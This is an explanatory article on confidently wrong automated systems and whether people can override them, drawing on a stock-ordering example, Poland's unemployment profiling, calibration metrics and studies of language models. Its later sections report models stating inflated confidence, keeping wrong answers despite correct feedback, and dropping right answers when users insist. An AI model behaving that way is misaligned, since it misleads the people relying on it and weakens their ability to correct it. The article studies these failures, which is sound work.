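# Confidently wrong AI systems and people who cannot override them

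## What does it mean for a system to be confidently wrong when nobody can override it?

Automated decision-making is the use of software to make decisions that people would otherwise make, such as how much stock to order, who qualifies for a benefit, or which payment looks fraudulent. Some of this software learned its behaviour from data, as the language models behind chatbots did, but much of it follows rules that a programmer wrote. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, counts both kinds as automated decision-making in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a review of what goes wrong when organisations assign a person to check such a system. Both kinds make mistakes, which people often notice and correct. The harder cases are those in which a system acts on a wrong conclusion as if it were certain, and the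 person who knows better cannot stop or correct it.

An invented shop shows the whole problem in miniature. Its database shows twelve cartons of oat milk. A worker sees an empty shelf, looks in the stockroom and finds nothing there either. The ordering program places an order when the count falls below four, so it orders nothing. The worker's handheld device lets her scan deliveries and print price labels, but it has no field in which she could enter that the cartons are gone. (Nor will the count fall by itself, since nobody can buy a carton that isn't there.)

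Three things coincide here. First, the count is wrong, which makes it a record error, meaning a difference between what a database shows and what is physically the case. Second, the program treats the count as settled, using that number alone to decide whether to order. Third, no correct report from a person can change the outcome in time. The problem would be smaller if any one of these were missing. If the program flagged items that normally sell every day but had sold none for a week, someone would go and look. If the worker could type a zero, the error would last only until she next walked past. Timing matters too, because an annual stocktake would eventually fix the record, but long after the customers had gone elsewhere.

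The worker can also be wrong. Suppose the twelve cartons are on a pallet behind the freezer and she missed them. If her report triggers an order, she has replaced a correct decision with a mistaken one, and the shop has to throw away the extra oat milk. Anyone arguing for giving people more power over automated systems has to count the errors people introduce as well as the ones they catch.

### Confidence, stated and implied

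Confidence here means the probability that a system assigns to its own conclusion being right. For language models, *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) distinguishes the probabilities that the model computes for each piece of text it produces, the confidence it states when asked ("I am 80% sure"), and the confidence that a reader can infer from its behaviour. A model's internal probabilities can match its results well while its stated percentages do not, or the reverse.

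A system is calibrated when its confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 90% of the answers it gives at 90% confidence are right. Calibration is a property of many answers taken together, and it differs from accuracy. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* points out that a model that always reports 70% confidence and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, though nobody can tell in advance which of its answers are right. A system is overconfident when its confidence is higher than the share of its answers that are right.

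A confident mistake doesn't prove that a system is overconfident. A perfectly calibrated system is wrong on one in twenty of the answers it gives with 95% confidence, and somebody may need to correct each of those errors. Better calibration makes such errors rarer at a given level of confidence, but people still need a way to correct them.

Current language models are some way from that ideal. In multiple-choice tests, *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found that models were more confident in an answer when it was their own than when a user had supplied it. For one group of wrong answers, confidence was close to zero when the answer came from the user and as high as 60% when it came from the model.

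The shop's ordering program does not compute a probability. Its confidence is implicit in how it acts, because it uses the number twelve as if it were certain. If an audit found that nine in ten of the shop's counts matched the shelves, then by acting on every count without a check, the program would be treating 90% accuracy as 100%. Many ordinary databases are probably overconfident in this sense.

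A system can also abstain, which means declining to answer or act, or passing the case to a person. The EDPS gives the example of welfare software that finds a conflict between an income record and the income a claimant declared. It argues that the software should alert an official and, where necessary, hand over the case. But the EDPS warns against assuming that this will happen. A system may register high uncertainty and still proceed because nobody built a way for it to hand cases over.

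*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that a language model's stated confidence and the confidence computed from its internal probabilities each helped predict when it would abstain. The internal measure was better at separating right answers from wrong ones, scoring between 0.63 and 0.75 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. Stated confidence, which is normally the only kind users see, scored between 0.53 and 0.60.

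### Four ways to intervene

A person overrides an automated system by setting aside, changing or stopping what it has decided. These are different acts, and a system may allow one but not the others.

Input correction means changing a fact that the system works from and letting it decide again. The worker changes the count from twelve to zero, and the program places its usual order. This repairs the cause, so tomorrow's decision will also be right, as will the decisions of any other program that reads the same count. But it helps only when a fact is wrong. If the program can't account for next weekend's street festival, it will order too little even with an accurate count.

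With an output override, a person replaces the decision itself. The shop's manager ignores the program and orders twenty-four cartons. Customers get their oat milk, but the database count is still wrong. When the delivery arrives, the database will show thirty-six cartons while the shelf holds twenty-four. The program will then fail to order in time again, and the manager will have to step in.

An emergency stop halts the system without putting another decision in its place. For AI systems that the EU's AI Act classes as high-risk, Article 14, in the European Commission's text of July 2026, lists the power to "disregard, override or reverse" an output separately from a stop button or similar procedure that brings the system to a halt in a safe state. Stopping is valuable when carrying on is worse than doing nothing. In the shop, stopping the ordering program would achieve very little, because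 its mistake is already to do nothing. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) includes a wider version, a "stop-the-line" authority under which operators may pause an entire system, without risk of reprisal, when they suspect a fault that runs through many decisions.

An appeal is a request that someone with the power to change a decision review it after it has been made. It usually comes from the person affected, who may know facts that no operator saw. An appeal can reverse a decision, and sometimes compensate for it, but it takes time and cannot undo what the decision caused in the meantime.

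### How an override goes missing

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) lists what a person needs to oversee a system effectively: the power to change what happens, enough knowledge of the situation, control over their own actions, and the intention to do the job properly. An override can fail if any of these is missing, and a Polish system for sorting the unemployed, used from 2014 to 2019, failed in several ways at once.

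The system was a scoring scheme that didn't need machine learning. In *Profiling the unemployed* (2018), published by the Berlin internet research institute HIIG, Jędrzej Niklas describes how job centres collected 24 pieces of data about each person, scored each piece from 0 to 8, and used the total to place the person in one of three profiles. The profile determined what kinds of help the person could apply for. About 2% of the unemployed were in the first profile, 65% in the second and 33% in the third.

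In the simplest case, no override control exists, as with the missing field on the shop worker's device. Poland's system had a similar gap at the input stage. Some of its data came from an interview whose questions sounded open, but the software accepted only fixed answers. It offered 22 answers to the question about a person's main obstacle to returning to work, and a clerk who heard a different reason still had to choose one of them.

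Sterz and colleagues add the case of the "pseudo-option", a control that exists but makes no difference. Examples include a stop button with a broken connection and a workplace that by default ignores what the person does. Such an arrangement looks just like real oversight from outside and on paper.

Perhaps more often, the override works but people have reason not to use it. Polish clerks could reject the computer's profile, but did so in just under 1 in 100 cases, according to early statistics reported in AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*. Mostly they lacked the time to consider decisions in detail, but they also feared repercussions from supervisors. The EDPS adds that some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from above. Sterz and colleagues suggest that even having to file a report after each override may lead people to let an output stand when they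 doubt that they could explain themselves well.

This reluctance could be classified in more than one way. Sterz and colleagues treat the reporting problem as one that can distort the overseer's intentions, whereas the EDPS describes fear of consequences as a lack of agency, meaning a lack of real authority to decide. The Polish evidence fits the second description better. In *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer*, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2022) drew on interviews, documents and statistics and found that clerks who were critical of the algorithm were still reluctant to overrule it, partly because of policy and the way the job centres were organised. Some clerks quietly worked around the system instead of openly correcting it, which may have helped the jobseeker but left no record to show others that the scoring was wrong.

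People with the authority to override a system may still lack the time or information to do so. Sterz and colleagues note that a person cannot use a control that is available for only a fraction of a second. The Polish advisers did slower work, but they had heavy caseloads, too little training and no clear guidance on when to override. The EDPS also reports that the system presented its results in a way that made it hard to judge whether they suited the individual. A person in that position is able and allowed to override the system but has no good grounds for doing so.

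Scott, Wang and colleagues (2022) write that the Polish system, like a similar one in Austria, gave jobseekers no right to question or appeal their profile. In theory a Polish jobseeker had to consent to profiling, but refusing meant losing unemployed status. Where a later check exists, the harm may come before it. The EDPS mentions software that picks out people for arrest and search. Officers may release a wrongly identified suspect once a human has assessed the case, but by then the arrest has taken place.

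### People who defer and people who overrule

People may also fail to override a system because they believe it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes this tendency, called automation bias, as relying too heavily on automated outputs while discounting information that contradicts them. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists' work with AI, uses a measure from earlier research. It records people's judgement before they see the system's output, then counts how often those who first judged correctly change their answer to match a wrong output.

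The Polish override rate doesn't measure this. A rate under 1% could mean that the clerks agreed with nearly every profile, that they deferred to the computer, or that they disagreed and kept quiet. Niklas found that many clerks treated the computer as the definitive decision-maker, while others used the profile as one part of a broader diagnosis and some adjusted it to what the unemployed person wanted, so all three were probably happening. They call for different remedies. Training might help a clerk who defers too readily, but it wouldn't help one whose manager has banned overrides.

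People also err by rejecting a system's output when it is right. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026), a review of research on how people and AI work together, describes algorithm aversion, in which people distrust a system even after seeing evidence that it outperforms them, and so ignore its correct predictions. Some may override a system from worse motives than distrust. Sterz and colleagues imagine a racist overseer of university admissions who overrides the system whenever it ranks people of colour highly, and they mention workers who change outputs to feel needed.

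The review considers automation bias often the more dangerous of the two errors. That may be true in many workplaces, but whether overrides help in any given one depends on how often the person is right when they disagree with the system. In the shop example, with invented figures, a worker checks 1,000 counts, of which 50 are wrong. She catches 40 of the wrong ones, but she also overlooks stock and so disputes 60 correct counts. If the database accepts all her reports, its errors rise from 50 to 70. If she searches more carefully and disputes only 10 correct counts, the errors fall from 50 to 20.

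The database was right 95% of the time in both versions, so its overall accuracy doesn't show whether to believe the worker when she disputes a count. Calibration doesn't show this either. In the second version, a program that assigned 95% confidence to every count would be perfectly calibrated across the 1,000 counts, but wrong in 40 of the 50 cases she disputed.

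## Why do AI systems give wrong answers with high confidence?

The shop's ordering program got its wrong number from a database. Systems that learn from data can also reach wrong conclusions of their own with high confidence. A system may have no way to answer "none of these", it may meet conditions that its training data did not cover, or it may treat a false statement in its input as true. Developers also mostly train and test language models in ways that reward guessing. Several of these causes can contribute to the same wrong answer.

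### Having to choose among known categories

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories. A supermarket scale with a camera might use one trained on pictures of pears, apples and oranges. For each picture, the classifier computes three raw scores, say 5 for pear, 2 for apple and 1 for orange. A common final step, the softmax function, turns these scores into percentages. It raises *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each score, which gives 148.4, 7.4 and 2.7, then divides each result by their total, so pear gets 94%.

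Now a customer weighs a quince. The three percentages must still add up to 100%, because the scale has no category for anything else. Suppose the quince is a poor match for all three fruits, so that every raw score is four points lower than before, at 1, −2 and −3. Softmax depends only on the differences between the scores, which haven't changed, so pear comes out at 94% again. The lower scores were the one sign that the fruit was unfamiliar, and the calculation discards it. (In a real classifier the scores may not drop at all, since nothing in its training required them to.)

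The 94% is an estimate of how likely the answer is to be right if the item is a pear, an apple or an orange. A shopper would assume that it covers other items too. Clerks using Poland's interview software had to make a similar choice, from 22 permitted answers, although that software used no machine learning. A developer can add a category for "something else", but no set of training pictures covers everything people might put on a scale.

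### Unfamiliar conditions

Patterns that worked in training can give wrong answers when a system is used on cases that differ from its training examples. Researchers call this difference distribution shift. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of asking whether a pound of feathers or a pound of lead is heavier, a question that may be rare in training text and that some models may get wrong.

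Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, tested 11 models, all now some generations old, and found that their confidence fell more slowly than their accuracy, which makes such errors more harmful. On average the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time, but the gap depended heavily on difficulty. In one test, the models guessed a person's age at death from their sex and current age, and estimated the probability that the guess would fall within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. Official life tables supply the real probability. When the guess had to fall within one year, the models stated a probability of 34.2% on average, but the real figure was 9.6%. On the easiest versions they were underconfident.

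People show the same pattern, and Michael and colleagues borrow an explanation from research on human confidence. Difficulty affects accuracy directly, but confidence is only a noisy indication of accuracy, so it changes too little as questions get harder or easier. On the life-expectancy test, the five models that reason at length before answering were much better calibrated, with an average confidence of 53.5% and a score of 54.2%. The six others averaged 66.5% confidence and scored 52.8%. The effect may therefore be weaker in newer models. Where it persists, a system that looked calibrated on an ordinary mix of cases will be overconfident on the hard and unusual ones, which are probably also the cases where a person on the spot is most likely to have information that the system lacks.

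### False and missing information

A system can also give a wrong answer because it accepts a false assumption in the question. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* reports a test in which researchers made up 200 species names and asked 57 language models to assign each to a category. The prompt allowed the answer "NA" for unknown species. In 33.6% of 11,399 responses, the models assigned a category anyway, treating the species as real. The rate ranged from 0.5% for GPT-5 nano to 92% for a small Llama model, so how well the "NA" option worked depended heavily on the model.

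Missing information has a similar effect. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) asked five models with public weights 142 factual questions, each once in full and once without naming the person or thing it was about. A question about Geronimo's tribe became "Of which tribe was this chief?" The models asked for clarification or declined to answer 33.7% of the incomplete questions and answered the rest. Among attempted answers, the error rate rose from 39.1% for complete questions to 52.0% for incomplete ones. The models noted that something was missing or stated their assumption in only 27 of their 471 answers to incomplete questions.

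Across both versions, 75.3% of wrong answers carried no hedge such as "I think" or "might", so the wording gave users little warning. Sadi and colleagues relabelled 247 replies after discovering that their raters had marked requests for clarification as wrong answers. They had also told the models to answer "accurately and concisely", which may have discouraged hedges and requests for clarification, so the figures could differ under another instruction. But the same instruction applied to both versions of every question, and wrong answers to the incomplete questions were hedged only slightly more often than wrong answers to the complete ones (27.3% against 22.3%, a difference that could be chance).

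Errors of this kind build up when one program's output becomes another's input. According to *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, an overconfident mistake by one AI component passes straight into the steps that follow. Suppose each of three steps is right 90% of the time, independently of the others, and each accepts the previous result without checking it. The last step may report 90% confidence, but the whole chain is right only about 73% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9).

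### How training produces guesses

Developers usually train a language model in two phases. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection of documents. Post-training, which has several stages, then turns the model into an assistant that answers questions. The assistant can repeat errors from the documents, but Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining would produce falsehoods even if every document were correct.

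A pretrained model assigns a probability to every possible statement, so anyone can use it to sort valid statements from false ones by accepting those whose probability exceeds some threshold. This sorting will often fail if valid and false statements look alike, as with the birthdays of obscure people. Kalai and colleagues prove that the rate at which the model generates false statements is at least roughly twice its error rate at sorting, minus two correction terms. The first is small when wrong answers far outnumber right ones (a birthday has 364 wrong dates), and the second is small when the model's probabilities match the text it learned from.

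For facts with no pattern, such as birthdays, the result gives a minimum error rate. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The number of facts that appear once is used to estimate how many never appear at all, a method that goes back to Alan Turing. Capital cities appear over and over, and models rarely get them wrong.

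Falsehoods are still avoidable in a finished product. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program with a database of answers and a calculator, which otherwise replies "I don't know", would never make anything up. Post-training could move a language model towards that behaviour, but in some respects it has done the opposite. Pretrained models tend to be fairly well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, and post-training makes them less so. OpenAI reported this decline for GPT-4 in 2023.

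### Why guessing pays

Kalai and colleagues blame the way developers grade their models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and zero for anything else, including "I don't know". A guess with probability *p* of being right earns *p* points on average, while abstaining earns zero, so guessing is better whenever there is any chance of being right. As a result, a model that always guesses will score higher on average than an equally knowledgeable one that abstains when unsure.

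A penalty for wrong answers changes this. If a wrong answer costs *L* points, a guess with probability *p* of being right earns *p* − (1 − *p*)*L* on average, which is more than zero only when *p* is greater than *L*/(1 + *L*). An examiner who wants answering to be worthwhile only above a confidence of *t* therefore sets the penalty at *t*/(1 − *t*). The penalty is 1 point for *t* = 0.5, 3 for 0.75, and 9 for 0.9. (The 2025 paper misprints the middle value as 2.) With a penalty of 3, a model that is 60% sure would lose 0.6 points on average by answering and should abstain, while one that is 80% sure would gain 0.2.

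Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used tests and found that nine graded answers only as right or wrong and gave no credit for abstaining. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the later version of the argument, shows how this grading affects rankings. On SimpleQA, a set of factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini scores slightly higher on accuracy than GPT-5-mini. But o4-mini answers almost everything and is wrong more than three-quarters of the time, while GPT-5-mini abstains far more and makes many fewer errors.

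The 2026 paper also tests a simple remedy on four models, in which each model answers a question twice and abstains if its two answers disagree. This reduced wrong answers in all four models but also reduced right ones, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it. The paper proposes including the scoring rule in the question, so that a model can guess when wrong answers carry no penalty and abstain when the penalty is high.

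That experiment shows how a scoring rule can make a useful safeguard look bad. It didn't involve retraining a model under each rule, so the claim that test scores cause the guessing reasonably assumes that developers train for the scores they publish. Sadi and colleagues' five models answered two-thirds of the incomplete questions, which fits the theory but doesn't prove it.

The incentive also does more to explain why models answer at all than why they sound sure, since a grader checking for the letter B will usually accept "probably B" as well. Another part of post-training may matter more for the tone. Developers often train models on the preferences of human raters, who, according to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), tend to prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones. A model that learns to score well with such raters will learn to sound confident whether or not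 it is right. Developers also don't seem to publish checks for this problem. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* examined the published reports for nine model families, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results in any of them.

### Measuring overconfidence on 100 conjectures

Researchers use several measures of how well confidence matches results, and one experiment shows how far these measures can diverge. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 unproved conjectures in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics, that it gave at least a 50% chance of settling in one or two focused sessions, and to state a probability for each. The model then attempted them all between 12 August and 1 September 2026.

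Khaitan and colleagues removed five conjectures with faulty wording and eight that had been settled before the forecasts, two of them by the model itself. The model solved 9 of the remaining 87, or 10.3%. Its average stated probability was 61.7%, which would correspond to about 54 solutions.

| Stated probability | Conjectures | Average stated | Solved | Share solved | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
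| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 2 | 4.8% | 47.7 |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 1 | 5.3% | 56.8 |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 3 | 17.6% | 54.8 |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 3 | 37.5% | 45.0 |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90.0% | 0 | 0% | 90.0 |

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy. The calculation sorts answers into bands by stated confidence, takes the absolute gap in each band, and weights it by the number of answers there. Here that is (42 × 47.7 + 19 × 56.8 + 17 × 54.8 + 8 × 45.0 + 1 × 90.0) / 87, or 51.3 percentage points, which Khaitan and colleagues report as 0.513. ECE is easy to understand, but it depends on where the bands begin and end. Zero is the best possible score, but a model that always says 70% and is right 70% of the time also gets it.

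The Brier score is the average of each answer's squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 for success and 0 for failure. A conjecture rated at 80% has a squared difference of 0.04 if the model solves it and 0.64 if it doesn't, so confident failures worsen the score heavily. Unlike ECE, the Brier score improves when a forecaster separates likely successes from unlikely ones, and on average a forecaster scores best by stating an honest probability. The model scored 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by saying 50% every time. Someone who knew the overall success rate in advance and said 10.3% every time would have scored 0.093.

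AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) depends only on the order of the stated probabilities, not their size. Here, it is the chance that a randomly chosen solved conjecture had a higher stated probability than a randomly chosen unsolved one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The 9 solved and 78 unsolved conjectures make 702 pairs. The model scored 0.714, so it ordered roughly 500 of them correctly. The hedges in Sadi and colleagues' study separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of only 0.56.

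These results are compatible because subtracting 40 points from every forecast would greatly improve the Brier score and the ECE without changing the order. The model's confidence was useful for ranking the conjectures. Of the 17 that it rated at 75% or more, 4 were solved (23.5%), compared with 5 of the other 70 (7.1%). A mathematician with time for only 17 problems would have done well to choose those 17.

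The same confidence was badly misleading as a probability. A rule like "go ahead if the chance of success is above 50%" would have approved nearly every conjecture on the list, and the attempt would have failed in 78 cases. Many automated systems use thresholds like this to decide when to act and when to ask a person. Khaitan and colleagues found that the model often mistook a promising first step for most of a proof. The conjecture it rated at 90% reduced to a set of inequalities that it could not prove.

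The experiment's design limits how far these results generalize. The model chose the problems and kept only those it rated at 50% or more, so the experiment did not test its forecasts for problems it expected to fail at. A calibrated forecaster would still have solved more than half of the problems it kept. Some problems were also closely related, and five of the nine solutions came from just two groups of linked conjectures, so luck with one method may have counted several times. The forecasts were for one or two sessions, but the attempts were part of an open-ended campaign with no fixed budget. Khaitan and colleagues tested a single model, and for some of the solutions the computer-checked proof assumes certain geometric facts. Still, the statistical uncertainty in the success rate runs from 5.5% to 18.5%, far below 61.7%.

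### How current models do

Models do better on questions with known answers than on unsolved mathematics, which is an extreme test. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, tests them on specialist facts in areas such as law, health and software. According to *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), the models get no documents or search tools and are told to answer only if confident. Each right answer counts +1, each wrong one −1, and abstentions and partly right answers count zero. The net score is the total as a percentage of the number of questions.

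In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68%, and a net score of 46. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so Fable 5.1 must have answered 22% of all questions wrong. It gave a partial answer or none to the remaining 10%. When it did not give the right answer, it therefore gave a wrong one about 69% of the time (22 out of 32). Artificial Analysis calls this percentage the hallucination rate.

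Google's Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest rate, 4%, but it isn't among the top three on net score, so it must have answered fewer than half of the questions correctly. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the best net score, 54, with a rate of 11%. The best choice among the three models depends on how much harm a wrong answer would do. Someone who can check every answer might choose Fable 5.1, while someone who has to act on answers without checking them would probably want one of the Gemini models.

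Part of Fable 5.1's 22% may be reasonable guessing. With a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer, a model can expect to gain by answering whenever it is more than 50% confident. The instruction to answer only if confident suggests a higher threshold but doesn't specify one. It is clearer that models have improved. When the test began in 2025, the best net score was 4.8 and only three models scored above zero. The current version has dropped questions that had become too easy, so the improvement is probably larger than the scores suggest.

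Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, tested six models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Zhipu, Alibaba, Google and Meta on work closer to an office job. The models answered 41 questions, three times each, using a folder of invented financial documents. The folder held only the documents needed for the answer in one condition and all the documents in the other. All six models were less accurate with the full folder, and 120 of their 167 wrong answers in that condition (72%) had a stated confidence of 80 or more out of 100.

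That figure may be too high, because Sánchez found that his grading program rejected some correct answers for their format, such as a different way of writing a date. Under a provisional rescoring, the share fell to about 50%. Even an accurate share would not measure calibration, since calibrated models also make confident mistakes. It is more informative to compare confidence with accuracy among answers in the same confidence range. With the full folder, GPT-5.6 Sol gave 118 answers with a stated confidence of 90 or more, averaging 98.4, and 81.4% of them were right. Anthropic's Fable 5 gave 81 such answers, averaging 93.5, and 88.9% were right. Those accuracies come from the original grading, so the true gaps are probably smaller. Sánchez, who works for a company called Toryx, is the only author and did the human review of the grading himself.

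A third test suggests that calibration doesn't simply improve with each release. *Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models 200 private multiple-choice questions. Someone who guesses among four options and reports 25% confidence each time gets a Brier score of 0.1875 on average. Five of the models did worse. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best, at 0.103, about level with the one human volunteer (0.105), who had internet access and a minute per question. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of the newest models in the test, had the worst score, 0.367. It is also a small, cheap model, and larger models generally beat smaller ones from the same generation. Its score is therefore a reason not to assume that newer models are better calibrated, but it isn't evidence that calibration is declining. All of these models have since had successors.

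### What question-answering tests leave out

A test of this kind needs an answer key, which can have faults even when the questions are carefully written. Sánchez later excluded two of his 41 questions as defective. Outside a test, the correct answer may never be known. If a benefits system wrongly refuses a claim and the claimant gives up, the refusal looks the same in the records as a correct one. Nobody can work out the system's calibration from such records, and a later version trained on them may learn to repeat the mistake.

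The tests also measure only the model, not the system around it. AA-Omniscience withholds documents to measure what a model has stored. A deployed system usually draws on local records, such as stock counts or income data, and its errors may come from those. A model with excellent calibration on general knowledge could still order no oat milk, because its training contains no information about whether a particular database is accurate. Many deployed systems, like the shop's ordering program, state no confidence, so ECE and the Brier score cannot be calculated for them.

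Wrong answers also differ in how much harm they do. Kalai and colleagues note that making up the meaning of an acronym does less harm than making up the capacity of a lift, yet an ordinary test counts each as one wrong answer. When the harms are unequal, the level of confidence at which a system should act, or should give way to a person who disagrees, varies from one decision to the next. An overconfident system will act too often, and this matters most where a mistake would do serious harm.

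Finally, these tests don't measure how a model responds when someone objects to its answer. A model that is overconfident at first may still change its answer when a person supplies the missing fact, while one that is well calibrated on average may keep its answer in the one case where the person is right.

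## Do language models accept correction from people who are right?

Language models often accept correction from people who are right, but not reliably. In experiments, they fix many wrong answers after correct feedback, yet some errors remain after ten rounds of it. They also abandon right answers when someone wrongly objects, and the models that accept the most good corrections tend to accept the most bad ones. Telling a model only that it is wrong can achieve almost nothing, while explaining the mistake and what to do instead fixes most errors.

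### Ten rounds of correct feedback

*Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested language models under conditions where correction ought to work. One model, the solver, answered a question. If it was wrong, a second model that had the correct answer and, for some tasks, a full worked solution wrote feedback on the mistake without giving the answer away. The solver then tried again with all its earlier attempts and the feedback in view, for up to ten rounds.

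Jiang and colleagues tested three of Meta's Llama models and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with and without extended reasoning, as solvers on nine tasks ranging from trivia to competition mathematics. They compared each solver's final accuracy with the accuracy it would have reached by using all the feedback it received. Every solver generally fell short of this target, and most of the improvement came in the first two to four rounds. Even the best solvers finished 15–25% below the target on AIME, an American mathematics competition, and 3–8% below it on GPQA, a set of hard science questions.

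To check whether poor feedback caused these failures, Jiang and colleagues had another model classify the questions that the two versions of Claude never solved on four of the tasks. The model's labels matched human annotators' labels in 96% of a checked sample. Depending on the task and version, 62.8% to 100% of the failures occurred despite clear and accurate feedback.

On multiple-choice questions, the models often returned to the same one or two options round after round, although trying each option in turn would have led them to the right one. Jiang and colleagues then had two Llama models write 25 answers in each round and discarded any that the models had already tried. Accuracy rose but still fell short of the target.

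Nobody has found why language models fail to accept valid corrections. On multiplication problems, the probability that the models assigned to their first answers didn't predict whether they would later correct them, which counts against overconfidence as the explanation. Neither familiarity with the subject nor the number of reasoning steps explained the failures, and different models got stuck on different questions.

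Some of what looks like resistance may be a lack of skill. In one task the solvers had to multiply numbers using the rules of base 16, and none got above 20% accuracy in ten rounds. They may have failed to understand the feedback rather than rejected it. The worker in the oat milk example reports a simple fact, that the shelf is empty, and a model needs no special skill to use it. *Feedback Friction* probably overstates how often a model would fail to take in a correction that simple.

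*User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) reports more favourable results. It compares how often models fix problems in a faulty response with and without an outside comment. On natural examples, a comment raised the share of problems fixed from 70% to 89% for a larger model and from 26% to 53% for a smaller one, though the smaller model still left almost half of the problems unsolved.

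### Too much confidence and too much doubt

A model may also be right when someone disagrees with it. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, measured how models respond to agreement and disagreement. They asked Gemma 3 12B, a small Google model, to choose between two latitudes for a city, such as 16.8 and 25.3 for Ban Pa Sak. They then told Gemma that another model, which they had made up, had answered the same question, and stated that model's accuracy, from 50% to 100%. The other model's answer agreed with Gemma's, contradicted it, or was left blank.

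Kumaran and colleagues also varied whether Gemma could see its own first answer. When the advice contradicted that answer, Gemma switched 85.0% of the time if the answer was hidden and 39.2% of the time if it was visible. When the advice was blank and the answer was visible, Gemma never switched. Seeing its answer gave Gemma no new information but left it about 21 percentage points more confident than it should have been.

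Gemma did more than copy the earlier answer it was shown. In a separate test, it had to pick the even number out of two, which it could do perfectly. When Kumaran and colleagues showed it the wrong number as its own earlier answer, it rejected that answer 74.5% of the time, but it rejected its real answer only 8.8% of the time.

Gemma also lost too much confidence when the advice contradicted it. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the amount it should have lost. Suppose a model is 80% sure of answer *b*, and a source that is right 70% of the time chooses *a*. The probability of *b* should fall to (0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7), or 63%, so the model should keep its answer but be less sure of it. When its first answer was hidden, Gemma's confidence fell 2.58 times as far as the rule prescribes. In the example, a fall that large would leave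 *b* at 37%, and the model would switch to *a*. Gemma's response to agreement was close to ideal, at 1.1 times the prescribed size.

Under Bayes' rule, a model facing two options should switch only if the adviser is more likely to be right than the model is, so advice with 50% accuracy should never change its answer. But when Gemma could not see its first answer, it mostly followed opposing advice of this kind unless its initial confidence was above about 77%. For advice with 70% accuracy, the threshold was 96% when it should have been 70%.

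In an ordinary conversation the model's earlier answer is visible, so both tendencies operate and partly cancel out. In this setting, Gemma's final confidence in its first answer was on average 8.6 points too high after contrary advice. That error is modest, but an average can hide cases where the model kept a wrong answer and others where it gave up a right one.

OpenAI's GPT-4o showed both tendencies. OpenAI's o1-preview also held on to visible answers, but Kumaran and colleagues couldn't obtain the probabilities they needed to check it for excessive doubt. All these models are now several generations old, and the advice supposedly came from another program, so the percentages may not carry over to a current model talking to a person.

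### Counting both kinds of mistake

A model is sycophantic if it agrees with users whether or not they are right, and stubborn if it keeps an answer despite good reason to change it. A model can do well on a test for only one of these faults by having the other. As an invented example, suppose users dispute 100 of a model's answers and are right about 60 of them.

| | Model yields | Model holds |
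|---|---|---|
| User is right (60) | 48 errors corrected | 12 errors kept |
| User is wrong (40) | 12 right answers lost | 28 right answers kept |

The model ends up with 76 right answers (48 + 28), compared with 40 before the disputes. A model that accepts every correction, right or wrong, would end up with 60, but it would get a perfect score on a test in which the user is always right. A model that never changes its answer would stay at 40, but it would get a perfect score on a test in which the user is always wrong.

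Which model is better also depends on how often users are right. If users were right in 90 of the 100 disputes, the model that always yields would get 90 right, while the model in the table, yielding at the same rates as before, would get only 79.

*Feedback Friction* covers only the first row of the table, because the solver received feedback only after a wrong answer. In *TrussTutor-Bench*, Apostolakis, Jahedazad and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when the user is wrong. They gave 13 models 200 engineering problems about trusses, the frameworks of straight bars that hold up roofs and bridges. In one condition, a simulated student submitted a correct solution but insisted it was wrong, citing a different result from friends, a professor and the textbook's answer key.

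Even on problems they had solved themselves, the models rejected the correct solution in 1.6% to 50.0% of cases, depending on the model. The same models detected 90.4% to 100% of planted errors when the student asked about a solution neutrally. A model's skill at checking work is therefore a poor guide to how it will respond to someone who insists.

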